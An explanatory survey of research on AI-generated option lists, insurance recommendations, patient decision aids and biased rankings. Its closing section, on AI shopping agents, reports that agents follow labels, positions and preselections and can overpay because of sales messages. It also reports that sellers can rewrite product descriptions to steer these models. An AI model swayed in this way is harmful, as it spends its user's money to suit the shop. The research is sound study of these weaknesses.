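To find the best coverage without testing every setting equally often, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez assumed that a shorter list never makes a person worse at finding the right answer, as long as the list still includes it. They call this assumption monotonicity, and it has two forms.

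The weaker form, interventional monotonicity, is about averages. If a group chooses "cat" correctly 80% of the time from "cat, dog, bear", a similar group should do at least as well with "cat, dog". Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people different lists. In the experiment, people did better with shorter lists, except on easy images, which nearly everyone got right.

Under the stronger form, counterfactual monotonicity, anyone who picks "cat" from the list of three would also have picked it from the list of two for the same image. No experiment can check this directly, because a person who has already studied the image with one list cannot see it for the first time with another. Averages cannot confirm it either, because the average would still improve if removing "bear" helped ten people and confused two who had been using the bear for comparison.

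The stronger form makes testing much faster. If someone picks the right label from a medium-length list, the researchers can infer that they would also have succeeded with any shorter list that includes it. If a list leaves that label out, someone who must choose from the list cannot get the answer right. If someone misses a label that is on the list, the researchers can infer that they would also have failed with every longer list. By starting in the middle, the researchers learn about at least half of the remaining settings from a single answer.

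To see how much depended on the assumption, they scrambled the results so that it no longer held. Even when they scrambled the results for every image, the setting their method chose was only 3.8% less accurate than the best one.

Researchers can sometimes disprove an assumption of this kind even if they cannot prove it. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) assumes that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one. A trial of two models could show this to be false if, among patients for whom the first model is right and the second is wrong, those whose doctors used the second model did better.

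### Counterfactual harm

A strict list can raise average accuracy and still cause mistakes that people would not have made alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) call this counterfactual harm in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*.

If counterfactual monotonicity holds, such harm is easy to estimate:

- If the person would have been wrong alone, the list cannot make the answer any worse.
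- If the person would have been right alone and the answer is listed, there is no harm. Working alone is the same as choosing from a list of every possible answer, and someone who succeeds with that list also succeeds with a shorter one that contains the answer.
- If the person would have been right alone and the answer is not listed, a strict list makes them wrong.

Only the last case counts as harm. With Y for the right answer, Ŷ for the person's answer when working alone and C(X) for the list, the rate of harm is

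H = P(Ŷ = Y and Y ∉ C(X))

A hospital could calculate this without trying the lists on any patients, by checking which answers the system would have listed for diagnoses its doctors have already made. An earlier definition by Jonathan Richens and colleagues starts from decisions made with the system, so a hospital would have to use the system, and perhaps cause harm, to measure it.

Here is an example with 1,000 past patients:

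| | Right answer listed | Right answer not listed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor right alone | 740 | 20 | 760 |
| Doctor wrong alone | 210 | 30 | 240 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The estimated harm is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. If the list also leads doctors to the right answer in 120 of the 210 cases they would have got wrong, correct diagnoses rise from 760 to 860.

The estimate is less certain if only the weaker form of monotonicity holds. Doctors who choose from a list that contains the right answer should then make no more mistakes on average than they would alone, or at most 210 in this example. But different doctors could make them. All 210 who would have been wrong alone might choose correctly from the list, while 210 others who would have been right alone choose wrongly. Harm could therefore be anywhere from 2% to 23%. The range was often just as wide in the researchers' own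 data. With the classifier from the first experiment, the upper limit was about 23% at every setting.

### Accuracy against harm

Longer lists cause less harm because they leave out fewer right answers, but they also help less. Suppose the hospital switches to a longer list that prevents only 8 of the doctors who would have been right from choosing the correct diagnosis, and helps 80 of those who would have been wrong to choose it. Harm falls from 2% to 0.8%, but correct diagnoses also fall, from 860 to 832.

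The hospital could set a maximum rate of harm and reject any list that exceeds it. The method of Straitouri and colleagues accepts a setting if (k + 1) / (n + 1) is no higher than the limit, where n is the number of past cases and k is the number that would have involved harm. With a limit of 1%, a hospital with 999 past cases could accept a setting that would have involved harm in up to nine of them, while a hospital with only 99 could accept a setting only if it would have involved no harm in any of them.

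The researchers tested this on two data sets. The first contained 32,431 labels from 145 people working alone, and the researchers used a statistical model to predict how those people would have done with lists from five different classifiers. The second contained the real choices people made in the strict version of the earlier experiment. Every setting that removed options caused some harm. On the noisiest images tested, the most accurate settings exceeded a 1% limit on harm. The conflict between accuracy and harm nearly disappeared on clearer images, which people working alone labelled correctly 86% to 90% of the time.

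Whether a hospital should give up 28 correct diagnoses to avoid 12 cases of harm depends on whether causing a mistake is worse than failing to prevent one. The principle "First, do no harm" suggests that it is, but a patient with a wrong diagnosis may not care which kind of mistake it was. The method also counts every mistake equally, so missing a blood clot counts the same as confusing two mild infections. The average rate of harm could also be low even if the rate in one group of patients is high.

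Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, raise a different objection, that comparing three treatments in pairs by counterfactual harm can produce a circle. B can be less harmful than A, and C less harmful than B, but C more harmful than A. They prefer to compare expected results, which always gives a consistent ranking. No circle can arise when labels are simply right or wrong, because a list that causes less harm than another in a direct comparison is also more accurate. But the objection would matter if a hospital used counterfactual harm to decide which treatments to offer.

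### Beyond image labels

Strict lists suited the labelling experiment because each image had one right answer and wrong answers harmed nobody. The participants also had no private information, since everything relevant was in the image.

Suppose a patient with a fever tells the doctor about a recent trip to a country with malaria. The record does not mention the trip, so the system lists only flu and pneumonia. This is a broken-leg case, and a strict list would force the doctor to enter a diagnosis she has good reason to think is wrong. The list's 95% coverage is an average across patients, so it does not guarantee that the list includes the right diagnosis for this one.

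If such cases are common, the exit becomes more useful, because the doctor knows something specific about the unlisted answer. In the example with 1,000 cases, raising m from 60% to 80% would bring the lenient total to 857, just above the strict total of 855. But having private information is not enough to make overrides helpful. The hiring managers and most of the bail judges could use what they knew, and their overrides still made the results worse.

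Letting people choose an unlisted answer can also affect how they use the list. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* describes an image-labelling study in which some people formed their own view and then checked whether it was on the list, while others used the list to narrow down what they considered. For the first group, a missing answer can be a warning to look again, but a strict list also stops them from choosing that answer. Some people may also use a listed answer as a clue to a similar unlisted one, which they could not choose from a strict list. The paper warns against generalizing from any single experiment about which method or coverage works best.

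Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez cite a study in which doctors and nurses used a Google tool that lists possible skin conditions and improved their diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases. This suggests that lists can help professionals, but it does not show whether professionals should be able to choose something that is not on the list.

When people choose for themselves, picking an unlisted option may not be a mistake. If a menu leaves out treatment B, there is no correct label to show what the lorry driver lost, so the hospital cannot calculate counterfactual harm in the same way. It would have to ask what the driver wanted, which the menu did not record. Restricting people to the menu also removes some of the symbolic value of choice.

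Responsibility is another reason to let people choose something that is not on the list. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, point out that people, not AI systems, are ultimately accountable for decisions and their consequences. A doctor who must answer for a diagnosis needs some way to avoid signing one she believes is wrong, even if restricting doctors to the list would produce fewer mistakes across the hospital.

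### Designs between strict and lenient

A designer does not have to choose between a locked list and an unrestricted "Other" button.

| Design | If the person thinks the answer is missing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Strict list | They must pick a listed answer | They cannot reach an answer the list omits |
| List that opens when empty | They can pick anything if the model finds no answer likely enough | No help if the model is confident and wrong |
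| Referral | They pass the case to a colleague | Delay and extra work |
| Exit with a reason | They can pick anything after explaining why | People may avoid the effort or write anything |
| Person proposes first | The system keeps their answer unless it looks very unlikely | Takes longer and may still drop a right answer |
| Unrestricted "Other" | They can pick anything | People may leave a good list by mistake |

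Requiring a reason would work if it discouraged more mistaken exits than justified ones. In the example, an unrestricted exit gained 30 correct answers and lost 38. If requiring a reason prevented half of the losses and a fifth of the gains, the exit would gain 24 and lose 19. The total would then be 860 correct answers, more than with either the strict or the lenient list.

It is uncertain whether people would respond this way. Somewhat encouragingly, the child welfare hotline's staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. But a long form could deter a busy doctor with a good reason as easily as one with a vague hunch. A short question such as "What do you know that is not in the record?" would probably be better. The answers would also help the hospital improve the model. If many doctors wrote "recent travel",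 the hospital could start recording it for every patient.

A hospital could test this by randomly assigning doctors to one of three rules: they must choose from the list, they may choose something else freely, or they may choose something else if they give a reason. It should report accuracy separately for cases in which the right answer was on the list and cases in which it was not, to show where letting doctors leave the list improved or reduced accuracy under each rule.

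*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) describes another approach, in which the person suggests answers before the system shows any. The AI then removes unlikely suggestions and adds likely answers that the person missed. The designer limits how often the system drops a right answer that the person suggested, and how often it fails to add a right answer that the person missed.

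The best way to do this, they prove, is to use one cut-off for answers the person suggested and another for answers they did not. For the patient who was short of breath, the model gave pneumonia a probability of 0.55, heart failure 0.30, a blood clot 0.10 and a collapsed lung 0.05. Suppose the system keeps a doctor's suggestion if its probability is at least 0.08 but adds a new one only at 0.40 or more. If a doctor suggested heart failure and a clot, the system would keep both and add pneumonia. A doctor who suggested nothing would see only pneumonia.

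The system takes the doctor's judgement into account but still limits the options. In tests on images, medical text and numerical predictions, the combined lists had better coverage than lists from the person or the AI alone, were shorter, or both. The tests measured the quality of the lists, not what people chose from them. People may change their suggestions once they learn how the system uses them, for instance by naming every illness they can think of. One version of the method therefore adjusts its cut-offs as the right answers come in.

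The 2026 paper by Noorani and colleagues extends this to conversations with several rounds and lets users define what counts as harm. A user could require the system to protect a right answer they had suggested once, or only one they had insisted on twice in a row. In an experiment with people solving picture puzzles, tightening or loosening these limits changed people's accuracy predictably. The system must be given the right answer after each case, which is easy with puzzles but can take months in medicine. It can also drop right answers, at up to the chosen error rate, so the malaria doctor would still need a way to choose her diagnosis when the system dropped it.

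People choosing for themselves should be able to pick an unlisted option without explaining why. Asking a doctor to justify an unlisted diagnosis is reasonable because the diagnosis can be wrong and someone else will bear the result, but a patient who wants treatment B should not have to prove that fatigue matters. The tool could link to the full list and include a clear warning about C to protect the patient from an obvious mistake.

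## Do people choose better for themselves when software recommends an option?

Someone who can see every option may still want help choosing. Health insurance is convenient for testing whether a recommendation helps, because much of the difference between plans is financial and researchers can estimate what each plan would cost each person.

### A trial with Medicare drug plans

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme, mainly for people over 65. Members can buy cover for prescription drugs from private insurers and change plans once a year. The cheapest plan depends on which drugs a person takes, yet only about 10% of members switch in a typical year.

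Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale (2019), in *How Do Humans Interact with Algorithms?*, tested a website meant to help with this choice. (They published the final version in 2024 as *How Do Consumers Interact with Digital Expert Advice?*.) The participants were patients of a large medical group in California, where 22 plans were on offer for 2017. The researchers randomly assigned 1,185 people to three groups:

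- The control group saw a reminder about the deadline and links to public sources of help.
- The information group saw a list of all the plans, with a star rating for quality and an estimate of what each would cost them in total, based on the drugs in their medical records.
- The recommendation group saw the same list with a score out of 100 for each plan, and the three highest-scoring plans carried the label "recommended for you".

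The score combined the cost estimate and the star rating, so it added no new facts about the plans. The second and third groups both saw the highest-scoring plans first, so any difference between these groups comes from the visible scores and labels.

| Outcome | Control group | Information group | Recommendation group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched plan | 28% | 1 point higher | 8 points higher |
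| Very satisfied with the process | 39% | 6 points higher | 8 points higher |
| Average fall in expected cost for 2017 | $112 | About $50 more | $94 more |

None of the information group's changes was clearly different from zero. The recommendation had a clearer effect, although the seven-percentage-point gap between the two website versions' switching rates is only suggestive. Both versions made people 5 or 6 percentage points more likely to end up in one of the three top-scoring plans, but this could be due to chance.

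The $94 is an average over everyone who was offered recommendations, including the fifth who never logged in and the majority who kept their old plan. Those in this group who switched could expect their new plans to cost $595 less than their old ones.

Three quarters of the control group spent more than an hour choosing a plan, and the share was 8 percentage points higher in the recommendation group, so the website did not save people time. The recommendation group also clicked around the website more than the information group did. They were more satisfied with the process despite the extra time, but felt no less conflicted about the decision.

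A cheaper plan is not always better. The cost estimates were based on the assumption that people would keep taking the same drugs unless they entered others. Someone who expects to need a new drug might sensibly pay more for a plan that covers it, but would appear in these figures to have wasted money.

### Learning about plans and being told what matters

Bundorf and colleagues distinguish two ways advice can change a choice. One is learning, when people find out something about the product. The other is interpretation, when the advice changes how much weight they give each feature.

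For two features, cost and quality, the value of a plan is

value = w × stars − cost

where w is how many dollars an extra star is worth to this person. Suppose one plan costs $900 and has three stars, and another costs $1,300 and has four. The second is better if w is above $400. A website that corrects somebody's mistaken belief about the $1,300 helps them learn. If the website puts a "recommended" label on the $900 plan, it has also assumed that w is below $400, much as a ranking of treatments assumes something about fatigue.

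The researchers estimated w from the plans people picked. The information group chose as if an extra star were worth about $740. The recommendation group chose as if it were worth considerably less, and they also cared less about well-known insurance brands. The plans the two groups held before the trial showed no such differences. Bundorf and colleagues conclude that many people are unsure how to value the features of a plan, and that an algorithm can change their preferences as well as their knowledge.

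Some people may instead have trusted the score without changing their minds about stars or brands, and their choices would look the same. A follow-up study in which they later chose without scores could help separate the two explanations.

The scoring formula came from an outside company and did not account for how much each person cared about quality. Bundorf and colleagues worry that such advice pushes people with different preferences towards the same choices. A designer could instead learn the formula's weights from similar customers' choices, but the software would then copy those customers' mistakes.

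### Who used the website

The researchers invited 29,451 patients, and 4% enrolled. In a 2020 draft, Bundorf and colleagues report that the patients who enrolled were younger and healthier than those who did not. About 96% of those who enrolled had used their online medical records in the previous three years, compared with 69% of everyone invited.

Among those who enrolled, the people who logged in were already more inclined to shop around. Even without the tool's help, they were about 17 percentage points more likely to switch plans than those who never logged in. Members of the control group did not know which version they would get until they logged in, so a difference within that group between those who logged in and those who didn't mostly reflects the people themselves.

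The researchers also used machine learning to predict how much each invited patient would have responded to the website. The predicted effects were largest among older patients, women, non-white patients and people who rarely used their online records. Patients with large predicted effects were the least likely to enrol. This evidence is weaker than the main results because the trial was too small to rule out that the website affected everyone equally. But it gives a health service little reason to assume that the people who volunteer for a tool need it most.

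### Fewer plans in Oregon

A shorter list can help even people who never look for advice. In *When Less is More*, Abaluck and Gruber (2022) studied health insurance for school employees in Oregon. The state negotiated prices for about a dozen plans, and each of roughly 240 districts chose which to offer its staff. Districts could offer at most four plans until 2012, when the state removed the limit. Because the state set the prices, a district could shorten its list without changing any plan's price.

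The researchers focused on the largest insurer's plans, which gave employees access to nearly the same doctors and differed mainly in how people paid. Some had higher premiums, while others had higher deductibles, the amount a patient pays before the insurance starts to pay. Fewer than half of the employees had the plan that would cost them the least overall. The average employee could have saved more than $500 a year, and one in ten could have saved more than $2,000.

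Longer lists of plans led to worse choices. After adjusting for differences between districts and employees, Abaluck and Gruber found that people offered four plans spent $128 more a year than people offered two, and people offered seven spent $450 more. They estimate that removing the limit on the number of plans, which raised the average from 3.5 to 5.4, cost each employee about $150 a year.

Employees chose about as badly from two plans as from seven, so choice overload does not fit the data as an explanation. The researchers estimated how employees weighed premiums, deductibles and other features when they had two plans to choose from, and again when they had seven. They then applied both sets of estimates to the same lists of plans. The average cost was $2,785 using the two-plan estimates and $2,790 using the seven-plan estimates.

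The longer lists contained worse plans. District managers tended to leave out plans that were expensive for their staff, especially those with high premiums for cover that few employees needed. When those plans were on the list, employees chose them too often.

### Why the list can matter more than the advice

In Oregon, 71% of employees kept their old plan if it was still available. Most of those who switched moved only one or two columns along the table of plans, to a similar plan with a lower premium, largely regardless of whether switching would save them money overall. Abaluck and Gruber call this "approximate inertia". It limits what advice can do, because advice helps only the people who act on it. People whose old plan is no longer offered must choose another, even if they are reluctant to switch.

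The researchers simulated both policies for employees who could choose from more than two plans. One policy removed the two plans with the highest average cost in each district, and the other gave advice good enough to save new employees about as much as the removal did.

| Policy | Yearly saving without inertia | Yearly saving with the usual inertia |
|---|---|---|
| Remove each district's two worst plans | $227 | $245 |
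| Give advice of matching strength | $248 | $175 |

The gap was even larger for stronger advice, which would save new employees $329 a year but saved existing ones only $192. Abaluck and Gruber cite a similar problem in a Medicare experiment, where letters with personalised information raised switching from 17% to 28%, but most people still did not switch.

This comparison is not a trial of lists against advice. It assumes that advice leaves inertia unchanged, which may be too pessimistic. If employees avoid unfamiliar plans because they fear hidden costs, a good cost estimate might reassure them, and the recommendations in the Medicare trial did get more people to switch. But those people had volunteered to use a website about insurance plans, so they were probably easier to persuade than the average employee.

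The benefit of a short list also depends on who shortens it. Abaluck and Gruber found in earlier work that removing plans at random would not help people. Oregon's managers chose reasonably well, and nothing suggests they earned more when their staff picked an expensive plan. In an open marketplace, insurers decide which plans to offer and can profit from low premiums that distract buyers from high costs elsewhere. The researchers think standardising the plans may be more useful there than limiting their number.

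### What a shorter list costs people with unusual needs

A list that is better on average can still leave out a plan that somebody needs. Suppose a district removes a plan with a high premium and generous cover. This saves 95 employees $200 a year each, but costs five employees with an expensive chronic illness $1,500 each. The average saving is $115 per employee, which doesn't show the losses of those five.

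To test whether more variety would change their conclusion, Abaluck and Gruber replaced two plans on each list with very different ones, one that covered everything and one with a $7,000 deductible. The gain from matching people to different plans was still small compared with the differences in average cost. Employees would have had to be ten times as sensitive to their own out-of-pocket costs for variety to make up for having more expensive plans on the list.

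This result partly reflects how badly people match themselves to plans. Removing the generous plan appears to do little harm because employees who would benefit from it may not choose it even when it is available. The plan could still have value for these employees, who might have chosen it with better help.

More precise lists could reduce the conflict. Removing the two worst plans statewide saved only $75 per person, because plans that were poor statewide were sometimes good choices in certain districts. Removing the two worst in each district saved $245, and removing the two worst for each individual saved $377. Software could make a list for each individual if it had data on what was unusual about that person.

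The software often would not know which doctors an employee needs. The Oregon figures compare plans with much the same doctors, so they can't show what happens when a shortlist drops the only plan that includes an employee's cancer specialist. Here too, a link to the full list would lower the risk, and most other employees would probably not use it, out of inertia.

### Patient decision aids

When options differ in more than money, there may be no single best one to recommend. Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites designed for such choices. They set out the benefits and risks of each option, and many include exercises to help patients work out what they care about. For the three treatments, an aid might explain what a 70% chance of recovery means and ask the patient to weigh a slightly better chance of recovery against weeks of fatigue.

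Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical studies, updated its review of these aids in 2024 to cover 209 randomised trials with more than 107,000 participants. According to *The Meaning of Screening*, an article about a game that explains prenatal tests, people who used an aid scored 12 points higher on a 100-point scale of knowledge. They were also nearly twice as likely to judge the risks accurately. If 30% of patients did so without an aid, about 58% would with one.

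Aids also made people more likely to choose in line with their own values, specifically when the aids included exercises about those values. The review found no sign of harm such as greater anxiety or regret. *Clinician Needs and Requirements for a Decision Aid Navigator* describes the regret result more favourably, as a decrease.

The evidence on knowledge is easier to interpret than the evidence on values. Researchers can test knowledge with a quiz, but to measure whether a choice matches someone's values, they must decide which choice those values support. A patient who says that both recovery and avoiding fatigue are "very important" could reasonably pick either option.

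Better knowledge also does not always change people's decisions. *Improving Breast Cancer Outcomes by Enhanced Activities in Early Detection and Diagnosis*, a 2026 study that combined earlier reviews, found that aids improved people's knowledge of cancer risks and the benefits of screening but had no clear effect on how many people were screened. If half of a group would attend screening without an aid, the study's estimate implies that about 47% would attend with one, with a plausible range of 40% to 53%. There were also possible signs of publication bias.

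Average attendance may stay flat because some people decide to attend after reading an aid and others decide against it, so a flat average is not necessarily a failure. But it makes it harder to tell whether the aid improved anyone's decision. The form of the aid may also matter. *Effects of Decision Aids on Decision Knowledge, Conflict, and Satisfaction* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed trials with cancer patients because the effects of decision aids remained unclear and differed between brochures, phone calls and websites.

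The Cochrane review compared aids mainly with ordinary care, so it does not show whether patients who have thought about fatigue would do even better if the software then recommended B. A trial could test this by giving all patients the same aid and adding a recommendation based on their answers for half of them.

### Recommendations that serve the seller

The designers of the Medicare website wanted people to find a good plan, but an online shop may have a reason to recommend the products that earn it more money.

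A seller can profit from bad recommendations even if customers know its motives. *Inflated Recommendations* (2025) analyses a firm that knows which products suit which customers. Some customers are picky and value a product much more if it suits them, while others are flexible. Suppose a product is worth $60 to flexible customers. Out of 100 picky customers, it is worth $100 to the 50 it suits and nothing to the rest. An honest firm that charges $60 would recommend it to only those 50 picky customers. But the firm can recommend it to 83 of them, including 33 it does not suit. Each of the 83 has about a 60% chance of a good match, so the product is worth about $60 to them on average, just enough to justify buying it. In the paper's model, this kind of policy is the most profitable as long as picky customers are not too common.

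Real shoppers can be less careful than that. In earlier experiments, people often chose a product because an algorithm recommended it, although better ones were available. In other experiments, people rejected algorithmic advice even when it would have helped. Shoppers may therefore be poor at telling which recommendations to follow.

*Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) also cites evidence from real shopping websites. Amazon displays its own brands more prominently than other products, and shoppers stay on the first page in 72.1% of searches. On the travel website Expedia, the order of hotels affected which ones people looked at, but it had no further effect on bookings once researchers accounted for which hotels people had looked at. A biased ranking may therefore harm shoppers mainly by keeping them from seeing better options.

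### A biased ranking of lotteries

In a real shop, researchers rarely know what each customer wants or what the algorithm aims for. Schleef controlled both in an online experiment with 284 Americans. The experiment first measured each person's attitude to risk, using the sure amount they considered as good as a 50% chance of $10. An answer of $5 meant the person was neutral about risk, and an answer of $3 meant they disliked it.

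The participants then chose from lists of lotteries that paid $0, $5 or $10 with various probabilities. In each round an algorithm ranked 20 lotteries and displayed the top ten. One algorithm ranked them purely by how good they were for that person. The other, the "platform algorithm", also tried to keep the payout low. It ranked each lottery by

value to the person − expected cost to the platform

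with both parts on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a cautious person likes a safe lottery that pays $4.50 on average exactly as much as a risky one that pays $5. The platform algorithm would put the safe one first because it costs 50 cents less. This person loses nothing from the swap, but someone who is neutral about risk gets no such compensation for a lower payout.

Everyone made ten choices with each algorithm, in random order. The screen labelled them "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2", and nobody learned what either was designed to do.

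| | Algorithm that served the person | Platform algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the lottery at the top | 44.6% | 21.3% |
| Average time per choice | 17.9 seconds | 18.1 seconds |

People noticed that something was different, since they took the top lottery less than half as often with the platform algorithm and looked further down the list. This did not fully protect them, and the lotteries they chose paid 70 cents less on average, down from about $6. After adjusting for each person's attitude to risk, the loss was equivalent to 57 cents. Part of the reason is that the algorithm also decided which ten lotteries they saw, so even careful readers could not choose one it had left out.

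### What people would pay for the better algorithm

Some researchers have proposed that platforms let customers choose between recommendation systems, perhaps from different companies. This would help only if customers can tell which system is good for them.

To test this, Schleef gave each participant a dollar before a final ten rounds. Participants had a 50% chance of getting each algorithm and could pay 2 cents for each percentage point added to the chance of getting the one they preferred, so spending the whole dollar guaranteed it.

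On average, people paid 14 cents towards the algorithm that served them, counting money spent on the platform algorithm as negative. This was more than the better algorithm was worth in winnings. Only one of the ten final choices could count towards the bonus, so each extra percentage point cost 2 cents but was worth roughly 1% of 57 cents, or just over half a cent. Anyone who cared only about money should have paid nothing, and the time savings were too small to justify paying.

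What people paid had little to do with how much they gained. Their gain, the time saved, their attitudes to risk and how the algorithms were numbered together explained only about 3% of the variation in payments. The most risk-seeking participants paid the most, nearly 40 cents on average, although that group was small. The platform algorithm had sharply cut their average payout, and they may have noticed this more easily than whether the lotteries suited their taste for risk.

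Schleef concludes that offering people a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect them. The lotteries differed only in their probabilities, whereas real products also differ in price, quality and brand, so judging an algorithm in a real shop should be harder. But the participants had only twenty rounds of experience, far less than someone who has used the same website for years, and they had only the lists to judge by. The experiment did not test whether a plain label, such as "this ranking also reflects what each option costs us", would have helped them choose.

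## Should an AI assistant pick for its user or offer a list?

A shopper with an AI assistant can describe what they want before seeing any products. A detailed description takes more effort than a vague one, but it may let the assistant find one good product instead of giving the shopper several suggestions to look through.

### Describing or searching

Suppose a laptop buyer cares about six features, such as weight and fan noise, and each feature has two versions. There are 64 possible kinds of laptop, only one of which is exactly right, and each preference the buyer describes halves the number that could fit. Assume the buyer takes three minutes to work out and explain a preference about one feature, and one minute to look at a laptop.

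| Features described | Laptops on the list | Minutes describing | Minutes looking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 0 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 16 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 2 | 15 | 2 | 17 |
| 6 | 1 | 18 | 1 | 19 |

This buyer does best by describing four features and choosing from four laptops. If describing a feature took only half a minute, the buyer should describe all six and let the assistant pick.

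Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026), in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, analyse the same trade-off mathematically. In their model, a product's value to a user is 1 if it matches their taste perfectly and 0 if it is unrelated. The user sends an imprecise message, the assistant suggests n products, and the user takes the best one. The aim is to maximise

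value of the best product − λc × I − λs × log n

where I is the amount of information in the message, λc is the cost of describing and λs is the cost of searching.

The best approach depends on how the assistant generates suggestions. Dong and colleagues expect generative AI, by default, to draw each suggestion at random from the products the user could plausibly want. In that case, the user should usually give a partial description and get several suggestions. If describing is too difficult, as when someone is window-shopping, the user should skip the description and browse.

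A better-tuned assistant keeps its suggestions closer to the message. Suppose the message matches the user's real taste with a value of 0.8. A product that fits the message exactly is then worth 0.8 on average, while a random draw from the plausible products is worth only 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. With the better-tuned assistant and many features, it is no longer worthwhile to mix describing and searching. If describing takes less effort than searching, the user should describe their taste carefully and accept one pick. Otherwise, they should just browse.

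That all-or-nothing result is a poor rule for designers because it assumes that search effort grows with the logarithm of n. Going from 32 laptops to 64 then adds no more effort than going from one to two. This may be realistic for someone skimming a page, but not for someone who reads the reviews. If search effort grew logarithmically for the buyer in the table, that buyer would also do best by describing either everything or nothing.

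Other parts of the model are more useful in practice. A single result makes sense when each result takes a long time to judge. Few people would read three versions of a long research report to pick one. When some features are easier to describe than others, the user should describe the easy ones and the assistant should vary the rest. Someone buying an armchair can easily state a budget but may not be able to explain what looks nice, so the assistant should list chairs in different styles at about the same price.

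No people took part in this research, and the model assumes that users always recognise the best product on the list. If they confuse some options, as the traveller Alice did with her routes, a good list also has to leave out options they are likely to choose by mistake.

### The pull towards the average

When people do not describe their taste fully, a single answer tends to be closer to the average than they would like. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, modelled this for tasks that people could also do themselves, such as writing. Their AI knows how tastes vary across the population but not what a particular user wants, so it produces

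output = w × message + (1 − w) × average taste

where w is between 0 and 1 and rises with the effort the user puts into the message. Users can accept the default, describe what they want, or do the work alone.

Suppose people want emails that average 150 words, with a standard deviation of 50 words. The table shows what the model implies for four of them. (It sets the cost of describing, λ, at 1 and the cost of working alone at 1.1, in units of the squared standard deviation.)

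| Length wanted | What the user does | Average length they get | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 words | Accepts the default | 150 words | 10 words |
| 190 words | Accepts the default | 150 words | 40 words |
| 225 words | Describes what they want | 203 words | 31 words |
| 300 words | Writes it alone | 300 words | None |

The largest errors affect people like the one who wants 190 words, whose taste differs noticeably from the average but not by enough to make explaining it worthwhile. People with the most unusual tastes end up closer to what they wanted because they write their own emails.

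If everyone uses the AI, emails will vary less than people's tastes do. Developers may then train the next model on those emails, making it harder to get anything unusual from that model. Castro and colleagues find that this loss of variety can reinforce itself, and that people who still work without the AI slow it down by keeping unusual examples in the training data.

Another remedy is to offer several suggestions, which Dong and colleagues argue reduces the pull towards the average. In the email example, someone who would not bother to write an instruction about length might still click on the longest of three drafts. This works only if the drafts differ in a way that matters to the user, so three drafts of 150 words each would not help.

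### Agents that shop

An assistant that buys things for its user has to choose from a list of products itself, and shops arrange those lists to influence buyers. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues measured how this affects AI models. They built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the products, varied prices and ratings, and added labels at random, then asked three models to buy something that would suit a typical person.

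All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. If Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it would choose the same product about five times as often in the middle of the top row. Labels also affected the models' choices, and the table shows how often each model would choose a product with a label if it chose that product 10% of the time without one.

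| Label | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and position still affected their choices when they received a plain text list instead of a web page. Telling them to ignore position and prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label, although position still mattered. A user who describes what they want therefore gets a better match and a recommendation that depends somewhat less on the shop's labels.

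Human shoppers also favour products near the top. But everyone who uses the same model is subject to the same biases, and an update can suddenly change them. One update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top one. Sellers can also adapt to the model. When Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping model, that product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the model. *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr, 2026) analyses a platform that earns more from one product. Such a platform could place that product in a position that popular agents tend to favour.

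More recent models are also susceptible to nudges. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) sent 3,600 agents to a simulated grocery shop to buy six items for a meal with friends. The agents ran on GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller model from each company. For each item, they chose between two products. In one version of the shop, one of the two was already selected. In another, one was labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction.

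| Version of the shop | Chose the promoted product, no reasoning | Chose the promoted product, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | 50% | 49% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| "Highest satisfaction" label | 96% | 98% |

More reasoning made agents slightly less likely to accept the preselected product and slightly more likely to follow the label. *Nudging Decision Models* (2026) adapted the experiment to three faster models that choose without generating text, and the preselected product swayed all three more than the label did.

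The user in the experiment had expressed no preference between the products, so these percentages are less alarming than they look. An agent that knows nothing else about two kinds of tomatoes has good reason to buy the ones customers liked best, and little reason to change a selection. The experiment does not show that an agent would ignore a user who had asked for the other kind.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how strongly sales messages sway models choosing between two equivalent products. They added a message to one product and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. Six messages had each won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, so they had seemed about equally strong. But the premium needed to reach an even split was 1.6% for one message and 21.4% for another. For $100 headphones, a user whose agent was swayed by the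 stronger message could pay up to about $21 extra.

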